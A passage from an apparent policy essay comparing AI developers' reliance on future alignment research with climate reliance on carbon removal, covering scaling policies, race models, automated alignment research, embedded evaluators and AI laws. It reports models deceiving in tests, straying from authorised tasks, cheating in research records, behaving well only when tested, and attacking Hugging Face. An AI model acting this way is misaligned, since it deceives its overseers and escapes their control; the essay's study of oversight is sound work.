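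The policy does not require a pause either, except in two situations. Anthropic must delay if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model and Anthropic cannot yet make a strong safety argument, or if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. Brinsa notes that Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as a statement that Anthropic won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research.

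Version 2.2 would have demanded more. It also had a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress into one, and it required safeguards at higher levels, backed by an implied promise to pause. A pause was far from certain, because Anthropic could have used the exception for rivals or argued that an expected model does not count. But it would have had to make either argument publicly while it was selling shares. Anthropic announced that it had reached the kind of threshold the promise covered less than nine months after dropping the promise.

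Anthropic made that announcement in a securities filing, which anyone can read. American law makes companies liable for misleading investors in such filings, which may help explain why Anthropic corrected the paragraph twice in 15 days. But the people who follow AI safety would have looked on the company's newsroom or policy page, and Zinner found nothing about it on either two days later.

### Commitments that held

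Anthropic's clearest success is the set of ASL-3 safeguards it activated in May 2025, even though it was not sure that its models had crossed the threshold for helping with chemical and biological weapons. The company credits the policy with pushing it to build increasingly accurate classifiers, because the rules made them a condition of launching a model. This was technology forcing inside a single firm, and it worked under conditions like those of the catalytic converter. An early version of the technology existed, and the company that had to improve it would lose sales if it failed.

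The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's account, but other developers have since adopted similar filters, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic also describes the cost as reasonable, but does not expect the higher levels to have a reasonable cost.

In OpenAI's best example, the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

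This is stronger evidence than the ASL-3 case that a safety rule can set a company back, since OpenAI gave up a major release with its rivals close behind. It also shows that developers can enforce an alignment standard without having solved alignment, as long as the misbehaviour shows up in tests. But a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would have passed. OpenAI held back a product but not its research, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the rule delayed the product line by weeks.

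### What openness cost

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop the promise to pause, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

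The signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so it is hard to tell from their number which criticism persuaded them. The number does show that weakening a commitment can damage an AI company's reputation, as missing climate targets did for few companies. The damaged company had announced its retreat and explained it. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post in April had complained that critics were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than they punished OpenAI, which the reader thought hardly took safety seriously.

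Public criticism is the only penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, and Mowshowitz argues that public anger was what had made the old commitments worth something. Critics would weaken that penalty if they went easy on Anthropic because it was honest. But if they punish only the retreats they hear about, they give the next company a reason to keep quiet. To avoid both problems, they would also have to find unannounced changes, such as the wider exception for rivals that Anthropic left out of its changelog in 2024.

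## Does the prospect of solving alignment make developers less cautious?

It might, but nobody has shown that it does. In several formal models, better safety technology leads competitors to take more risk. The evidence about real AI developers is much weaker, and competition alone could explain most of their hurry.

Safeguards that already work can make developers less cautious, just as better brakes can make drivers less cautious. A safeguard that hasn't been invented yet can have this effect only if developers believe that it could repair the damage afterward, or that building more powerful AI is the way to get it.

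### Safer steps, but more of them

Suppose that each development step, such as training a much more capable model, carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, and that a firm takes four steps a year. Its annual risk is 1 − 0.99^4, or about 3.9 percent. If a safety advance halved the risk per step and the firm still took four steps, its annual risk would fall to about 2 percent. If it took ten, its annual risk would rise to 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9 percent, even though each step was safer. At eight steps, the annual risk would be about the same as before the advance.

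This can be a rational choice for the firm. Suppose a disaster would destroy it, and that each year its first four steps would each add more than 1 percent to its value, while the next six would each add between 0.5 and 1 percent. It makes sense for the firm to stop after four steps if each carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, and to take all ten if the risk per step is 0.5 percent. The firm gains, but people outside it may not, because they would also suffer in the disaster and may get little of the extra profit.

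The result depends on how strongly the firm responds. With six steps, the annual risk would be about 3 percent, still below the original 3.9 percent.

The effect also depends on the firm knowing how much the safety advance reduced the risk. If the firm believes that the risk per step has halved when it has only fallen to 0.8 percent, ten steps carry a risk of about 7.7 percent. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that proportional disagreement about the size of a risk changes little, but that disagreement about how much safety work reduces the risk matters a great deal. Developers could easily overestimate their progress on alignment, because they have no reliable way to check a model for hidden aims.

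### Two states and a dangerous technology

In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) worked out when the prospect of safer technology makes competitors in a race less cautious. They model two states that compete to be first to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3 and may rise by one level in each period. A state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, from level 2, use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

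A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by less. In one example, losing lowers it by 0.3, each use of the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, and one state starts at level 2 while its rival starts at level 1. Stafford and colleagues varied the risk of the most powerful version and found that the states changed their behaviour at about 17 and 20 percent. The last column below shows the results of applying the model's rules to the same numbers.

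| Risk per use of the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both use the most powerful version | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version | 17% |
| 5% | Both always use the most powerful version | 5.3% |

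Cutting the risk per use from 22 to 16 percent makes a disaster more than four times as likely, because the danger had deterred the states. Further improvements reduce the overall risk, but even when the risk per use falls to 5 percent, a disaster is more likely than it was at 22 percent.

Safety improvements backfire in this way only while the rivals are holding back. Once both states are already using their most powerful version, a safety improvement makes the race safer. Bitter enemies are more likely to do this, since losing is worse for them. Stafford and colleagues therefore do not oppose safety research. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share partial results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making weaker versions safer so that states have a good alternative to the most powerful one.

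If AI developers are already racing as fast as they can, alignment research can't be speeding them up. The worry that it will make them less cautious makes sense only where they still hold back for safety reasons, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

The model is about states and weapons, and it assumes both sides know the risks exactly, but AI developers do not. Stafford and colleagues got similar results with more than two racers and when even the highest level of knowledge was not perfectly safe.

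### When safety research slows a race

Safety research can also discourage racing. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. If the danger of being ahead of safety research is low, the firms race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

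Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year if they race, that safety research advances at half their top speed, and that outpacing it is equally dangerous whatever the margin. If they keep pace with safety research instead, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. Racing adds another 10 points, so it benefits both firms as long as the risk of disaster is below about 10 percent a year. If safety research advanced at three-quarters of their top speed, racing would add only 5 points, and it would benefit them only if the risk was below about 5 percent. Firms that count only their own profits can therefore rationally accept a yearly risk that most people would find appalling.

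Whether safety progress makes developers more cautious depends on the kind of progress. Firms have a reason to wait for safety research if it speeds up, but a method that makes it less dangerous to develop AI before that research is done gives them a reason to race.

A method of that kind could also undermine an agreement to stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. Using a separate model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that firms take this position only when the risk is high compared with the profit from continuing. When the risk is low, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. A safety advance that made the risk look small enough could therefore make a firm unwilling to stop even if its rivals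 did.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) shows how much competition could speed up AI development even without any hope of solving alignment. In Gan's model, three competing AI laboratories each put half of their computing power into making AI more capable and 5 percent into safety. They take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If a common rule bound all three to the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 4.1 percent.

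The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is an illustration, not an estimate. The scenario is useful because it explains why the laboratories race. Each wants the commercial prize for arriving first and counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In the scenario, they do not expect a later repair, and their safety effort is fixed. Even if every laboratory had to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall only to 53.6 percent.

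In most of these models, waiting helps because safety knowledge improves in the meantime. Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. The prospect of solving alignment is then a reason to slow down. The prospect of carbon removal has the opposite effect in climate models, because it makes emitting now look cheap. A developer who treats the prospect of alignment as a reason for speed has to claim that faster progress in AI will produce the missing safety research.

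### The plan to have AI do the alignment research

OpenAI and Anthropic both make a version of that claim. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company's most urgent priority is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on the alignment problem. He wrote that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

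*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a plan might work. Developers first build AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that these agents are not secretly pursuing their own aims. The agents then help gather evidence that the next, more capable generation is safe, and that generation does the same for its successor. People hand over more of the research at each stage, and eventually most of it. The plan relies on each generation being only a little more capable than the one before, so that checking it remains feasible.

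This plan has the four parts of a technology-dependent pledge. The promised result is safe AI far more capable than people, and the activity that continues is building stronger models. The assumed technology is an automated researcher that can solve alignment. The fallback if that fails, Pachocki says, is that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he does not say what would show that this was needed.

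#### The case for it

One defense, made in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that automated research would help greatly because human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow. Pachocki adds that past progress on alignment has depended on progress in AI generally. Training models on human feedback made early AI assistants possible, and models that reason in writing let overseers read that reasoning for signs of trouble.

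Anthropic has tested the idea twice in 2026. *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April, reported an experiment in which a weak model had to teach a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and partly on coding (0.47), but it produced no statistically significant gain on one of Anthropic's production models.

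In August, Anthropic asked Claude to reduce ten known kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Claude found methods that improved all ten scores without harming the abilities that Anthropic checked. On deception, it closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for methods proposed by experienced safety researchers. The comparison favours Claude, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas.

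In the result most relevant to the plan, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65 percent of the stronger model's safety gap. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72 percent.

#### The critics' reply

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if no AI system tried to sabotage it. Researchers cannot measure alignment directly, because they cannot safely put an AI in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results show about alignment. People are poor at such judgements, and AI agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

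A second problem arises when developers combine the evidence. Suppose five studies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If all five depend on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, that chance is at least 5 percent, no matter how many similar studies the agents add. Copies of one AI model share training and blind spots, so their errors are more likely to coincide than those of separate human teams.

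Errors can also build up from one generation to the next. If each generation's assessment of its successor has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60 percent. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment the first sign of a mistake could be a dangerous system already in use.

Anthropic's studies do not answer this objection, because both used problems with a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper behind the August results, draws the same distinction between its tasks and ones that are hard to supervise. Anthropic argued in April that the methods its agents found for weak teachers might one day help to train AI to judge those harder tasks. That is the best reply to the critics so far, but nobody has shown that this approach works.

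The August study also illustrates the worry about shared blind spots. Claude Opus 4.8 did much of the research and also checked about 1,600 records of that research for cheating, which it found in 39. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning is already "progressively diminishing".

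### What developers do

A developer can believe in this plan and still be cautious. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that investing in safety was not enough and that developers must also slow down so that safety work can keep up. The forum essay that praises automated research also stresses that the amount of time the automated researchers have matters.

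These are versions of the "do both" answer in the carbon removal debate, and they share its weakness of not specifying the proportions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, which could mean 5 percent or 30. Gan's 5 percent for safety is assumed, not measured. OpenAI did give a number in 2023, when it promised a fifth of its computing power to safety, but it reportedly never came close to delivering it.

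Even exact spending figures would not show whether the prospect of solving alignment makes developers less cautious. A developer that spent more on safety and also moved faster might have become less cautious because it expected alignment to be solved, or it might have sped up for other reasons and spent more on safety to compensate. As with carbon removal, outsiders would need to know what the developer would have done without that prospect.

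OpenAI's behaviour in September 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether the prospect of solving alignment makes developers less cautious. On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI also reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. It had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, also noted the contrast with Pachocki's essay. But Pachocki was not confident about alignment, so overconfidence explains OpenAI's behaviour poorly. Competition explains it better. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who think they cannot safely slow the race alone and want governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint.

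Laboratory evidence also supports the competition explanation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that players responded to their opponent's previous move. The experiment did not test whether the hope of a later fix changes people's choices, and its participants were playing a game, not running AI companies.

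Developers' own rules provide the clearest link between better safeguards and more activity. An if-then commitment lets a developer go ahead once its safeguards are ready, as Anthropic did with its filters against weapons requests. Such a rule raises the total risk if the safeguards are worse than the developer thinks, or if they lead to many more launches. Anthropic's experience does not show that either has happened.

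Measured alignment has been improving, which may encourage developers to go faster. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, says that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In the toy example, this would mean a lower risk of failure at each step but a larger disaster if a step fails. A developer that watched only the failure rate would then be overconfident.

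### How close is the comparison with carbon removal?

Outsiders can check how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a plant has removed, which is how the shortfall at the Orca plant in Iceland came to light. Alignment has no agreed test, so a failed method may look like a success, and a developer may become less cautious as a result. This makes relying on future alignment riskier than relying on carbon removal. The lack of a test does prevent one abuse, because nobody can sell alignment credits or formally offset a dangerous model with a safe one. Of the three ways carbon removal can delay emissions cuts, the most relevant to AI is therefore that people ease off because they expect a solution, which is also the hardest to detect.

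A temperature overshoot is partly reversible, although some of its effects, such as the loss of ice sheets, are not. If people lost control of a highly capable AI system, they might have no chance to try again, so a late solution could be useless. This is the most serious difference between the two problems, and it strengthens the argument against relying on a later repair. But AI developers would suffer in such a disaster themselves, whereas most people who now rely on carbon removal will not live to see whether it worked. Developers therefore have a reason for caution that an airline lacks, though it is weaker than it seems if they count only their own losses.

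Climate harm builds up over decades, while AI developers release new models within months of each other. A government has time to notice that carbon removal is behind schedule and cut emissions faster, but regulators may have only one or two product cycles to respond to an AI developer. But a short schedule also makes it harder to leave the problem to successors, because the executives who make the promise will probably still be in charge when it falls due. Waiting also does less harm in AI. In Gan's model, a laboratory that halves its research share from the start arrives about four months later, while postponing carbon removal can commit people to decades of extra warming.

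Restraint should be easier to arrange in AI than in climate policy, because only a few companies build the most advanced AI, whereas nearly 200 countries have filed climate pledges. Gan finds that each laboratory races harder as the number of competitors grows. But Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems until release, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of development. Gan calculates that such an agreement would not slow the race.

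The strongest point in AI developers' favour is that their product may help invent the missing technology. Burning more kerosene does not improve carbon capture, but a more capable model may do better alignment research, as Anthropic's experiments suggest. This makes the developers' promise more plausible than an airline's, but it also gives them a better excuse to keep building. The argument justifies building a model that can do the research, then using it mainly for that purpose before building the next one. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays covers all its research, so it does not show how much of that labour went into alignment and how much into making the next model more capable.

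## How can a pledge be written to bind even if the technology fails?

A company or government cannot guarantee that a technology will arrive, but it can commit to what it will do if the technology doesn't. Most pledges omit this commitment. A penalty alone is not enough, because it can fall on people who cannot fix the problem, as it did with spent nuclear fuel in the United States. Climate researchers have proposed several ways to make the pledger responsible, and AI developers and lawmakers have begun to try rough equivalents.

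### Separate targets for cuts and removal

Under a net-zero target, a government that misses an emissions cut can plan more carbon removal instead and still claim to be on course. In *Beyond “Net-Zero”* (2019), McLaren, Tyfield and colleagues proposed separate targets for emission cuts and removal, each with its own amount and timetable. If removal failed, the cuts would still be due.

For example, if farmers had to cut emissions first, instead of offsetting them with carbon stored in soil, they would probably produce less beef. The land this freed could remove more carbon than the sector needed to cancel its own emissions.

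McLaren and colleagues propose either keeping removal credits out of carbon markets or lowering the cap to make room for them. Suppose a market has a cap of 100 million tonnes and regulators expect 10 million tonnes of removal credits. If they admit the credits without changing the cap, companies can emit 110 million tonnes. If they lower the cap to 90 million, companies can emit 100 million, so even if the stored carbon later escapes, net emissions won't exceed the original cap.

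The proposal came out of interviews and workshops with 80 people from nine countries. McLaren and colleagues also cited a UN meeting in Nairobi in March 2019, where American and Saudi delegates objected to a statement that geoengineering should not replace faster emission cuts. Some governments evidently wanted removal to replace cuts, though that does not show they would otherwise have cut more.

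Sweden has used a version of this design since 2017. Its target is net zero by 2045, and cuts inside the country must bring emissions at least 85 percent below 1990 levels. The European Union aims for a 55 percent cut by 2030 but counts no more than 225 million tonnes of removal by land and forests toward it, so emissions themselves must fall by about 53 percent.

Separate targets complicate the accounting for methods such as BECCS, which both emit and remove carbon, and regulators would have to avoid counting the same tonne twice. Oil companies and airlines would also have less reason to invest in removal if they could not use it to offset their emissions. McLaren and colleagues accept both drawbacks. A government can still miss a separate target, and the EU will probably miss the one for its land.

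### Making the emitter owe the removal

Having two targets makes a shortfall visible, but it doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for fixing it. A carbon removal obligation makes the emitter responsible. A company that emits a tonne of carbon dioxide takes on a legal debt to remove a tonne by a fixed date, and it pays a yearly charge until it has done so. *The Carbon Removal Obligation* (Bednar 2025) sets out the scheme in detail. Michael Obersteiner, who had proposed BECCS as a backstop in 2001, co-wrote an early version.

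The charge changes the calculation that made waiting look cheap in climate models. In the earlier example, cutting a tonne today costs $100, removing it in 45 years will cost $200, and the discount rate is 5 percent.

| Yearly charge per tonne | Cost of waiting, in today's money | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $22 | Wait |
| $3 | $76 | Wait |
| $5 | $111 | Cut now |

The company's choice changes at a charge of about $4.40 a year. A shorter deadline would change it too. If the company had to remove the tonne within ten years, waiting would cost about $123 even without a charge.

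The company that owes the removal may not exist in 45 years. If 1 percent of companies fail each year, about 36 percent will be gone by then. To address this, Bednar proposes that banks guarantee the removal and charge risky emitters more, under a public authority that works somewhat like a central bank. In simulations, the charge led to faster emissions cuts in the near term and to earlier, less drastic removal.

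Under rival designs, emitters pay a deposit at the start and get it back once they have removed the carbon. This is safer but ties up a lot of money. Governments could instead collect a tax and save the money to pay for carbon removal later, but Bednar estimates that a global fund might peak at around one year of world economic output, and a government in a crisis would be tempted to spend it on other things.

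Carbon removal obligations are still a proposal. The closest working examples are the bonds that mining companies post to guarantee they will restore the land, and the funds that pay for closing nuclear plants. Some of those funds have collected too little money.

The main weakness is political, because companies that owed large sums for carbon removal would lobby hard to have their debts cancelled. In European Commission scenarios that Bednar cites, the EU exceeds its carbon budget by 22.5 billion tonnes by 2050. Removing that much would cost $4.5 trillion at $200 a tonne. Bednar expects banks to resist cancellation because it would disrupt their balance sheets too, but no one has tested this.

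### Paying for a product before it exists

Buyers can also promise to pay for a technology if someone delivers it. The best-known example is a fund for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to the fund.

Manufacturers bid to supply part of a target of 200 million doses a year for ten years, and each earned a share of the fund equal to its share of the target. They could charge poor countries and their donors no more than $3.50 a dose in the long run, and the fund added $3.50 a dose until a manufacturer's share ran out. A company that promised 30 million doses a year would earn 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million, enough to add $3.50 to each of the first 64 million of its 300 million doses. The first deliveries came in 2010, and more than 150 million children had received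 the vaccines by 2018.

If no vaccine had appeared, the donors would have kept their money. But the first two suppliers, GSK and Pfizer, were close to finishing their vaccines when the fund opened, so the fund mostly paid for factories. A buyer can write a contract for a vaccine because regulators know how to test one. No one could yet write an equivalent contract for AI alignment, because no one knows how to specify what would count as delivery.

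Frontier, a group of carbon removal buyers, copied the idea. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey founded it in 2022 with $925 million to spend by 2030, to be paid mostly on delivery. That would buy over 9 million tonnes at $100 a tonne, but fewer than 2 million at $500. A purchase commitment binds the buyer only to pay. If the removal never arrives, Frontier's members owe nothing, and the arrangement doesn't require them to emit less.

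### Judges and delivery risk

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 sets a legal limit on emissions for each five-year period and requires ministers to prepare policies that will meet it. Campaign groups, including Friends of the Earth and ClientEarth, have used the act to challenge two plans in the High Court.

In July 2022 the court ruled the government's Net Zero Strategy unlawful, because the minister who approved it had not known how much each policy would contribute. Officials' figures added up to only about 95 percent of the cuts needed for the mid-2030s, and the published strategy left out this shortfall. The government wrote a new plan with more numbers, but in May 2024 the court ruled that one unlawful too, because the minister had assumed without evidence that every policy would deliver in full.

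That assumption matters because a plan whose policies add up to 97 percent of the required cuts will achieve only about 78 percent if they deliver four-fifths of what officials expect. Anderson and Peters had complained that climate models set the chance of failure at zero, and the 2024 ruling stopped a British minister from making much the same assumption.

But the court could order only a better plan, and the replacement did not appear until October 2025. The rulings also depend on an act that Parliament can repeal. The Conservative Party, which was in government when both unlawful plans were made, promised that same month to repeal it.

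### Setting safeguards and budgets in advance

An AI developer can decide on safeguards before any model needs them, while no launch date is at stake, as Anthropic did with its filters against weapons requests. But rules written for more distant dangers may turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's 2026 policy specifies safeguards only for the next level of ability, and according to Williams and Freund, the company considers going further "overly rigid."

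A developer could instead specify the test a safeguard has to pass and leave the method open, as the Clean Air Act limited grams of pollutant per mile without requiring a catalytic converter. For filters, the test might be how many hours expert attackers need to get past them. To test AI models for hidden aims, developers would first have to agree on what to measure.

Spending is easier to fix in advance than results because the developer controls it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. OpenAI made this kind of commitment when it promised a fifth of its computing power, but it set no schedule. A better pledge would commit a share of the computing power in use each quarter and have an outsider publish the figure.

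A budget pays for research but doesn't guarantee results. A company could also relabel product work as safety research, because training a model to follow instructions serves both purposes.

A developer that must publish risk reports has to explain why it went ahead. Under Anthropic's policy, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve a report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on the argument that Anthropic adds little to a danger its rivals already create. But Anthropic writes the report itself, and the public version can be more reassuring than the private one, as it was in August.

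### Outside assessors

Several groups now check developers' work from inside. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that testing finished models is not enough. Autonomous systems at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the problem arose long before outsiders usually test a model.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require them to remove information in certain categories, and decides what belongs in them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company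 they assess.

OpenAI followed in November with four groups, which it introduced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below also draw on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Group | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
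| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI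 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of groups and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

The limits on publication matter most. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Under these rules, a company can still withhold information but cannot hide that it has done so.

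The arrangement has already run into this limit at Anthropic, where METR's study of how fast AI was accelerating the company's research had to leave out most of its best evidence. In METR's earlier exercise with four developers, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies removed little that affected the conclusions. The later study probably differed because it dealt with research speed, which rivals would want to know about. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the missing material, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December to hand it over and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A regulator bound to secrecy could read the evidence without publishing it, as bank supervisors do, but no law yet provides for one.

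Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has also warned that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare. None of the assessors can stop a training run.

### What the laws require

Three sets of rules now cover the most advanced developers in California, New York and the European Union.

| Rules | What they require | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, explain major changes within 30 days, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | Outside audits and any minimum standard for releasing a model |
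| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state office | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, which the legislature had first passed |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Developers that sign must define levels of risk in advance, judge whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead, and in many cases use outside evaluators | Common limits, since each developer sets its own |

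The EU code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance with the EU's mandatory AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

SB 53 deals well with quiet revision, because a developer that weakens its framework has to publish the new text and its reasons, but it doesn't prevent the revision. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, so the state may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in the company's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

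In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill that required yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Lobbying by technology companies also weakened its replacement, SB 53, according to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. The state may now be moving back towards the stronger version. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes an order of 18 September in which Newsom asked agencies for recommendations on mandatory outside verification, embedded auditors and emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps two months later. Moses expects the federal Justice Department to resist any binding standard.

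### A strict promise or a modest one

Strict promises are easier to break, but a modest promise may only commit a company to what it would have done anyway. Suppose a developer would spend 4 percent of its computing power on safety research without any promise. Keeping a promise of 20 percent would add 16 points, and keeping a promise of 6 percent would add 2. If the developer has a 20 percent chance of keeping the strict promise and a 90 percent chance of keeping the modest one, the expected gains are 3.2 and 1.8 points. The strict promise has the higher expected gain even though the developer will probably break it.

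The answer changes if a broken promise does harm. Lawmakers may put off a law because they trust the promise, as some people apparently did with Anthropic's promise to pause. If each broken promise does as much harm as losing 3 points of safety research, the strict promise is worth 0.8 points and the modest one 1.5.

Williams and Freund preferred Anthropic's honest retreat but still saw a real loss in it. A pause would have shown governments that the company thought the danger was serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release will not have the same effect.

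A pledger can avoid some of this dilemma by putting both kinds of promise in one document. It can commit unconditionally to what it controls, such as spending, testing and publication, and state what will happen if it misses the result it cannot guarantee. The 1975 interim limits on car exhaust worked this way.

### Two pledges rewritten

Australia's 2021 plan left 15 points of its net-zero target to unnamed breakthroughs. The government could have written this instead:

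> Australia will reach net zero by 2050. Existing and emerging technologies, with offsets, will supply 85 percentage points of the reduction from 2005 levels. The government assumes that livestock feed supplements, low-emission cement and carbon removal will supply the other 15, each in the amount listed here. In 2035 the Climate Change Authority will measure what each one delivers. If any supplies less than a fifth of its amount, the industry relying on it must make up the difference from 2036, by producing less or by paying for coal power stations to close early. Only Parliament can change this rule.

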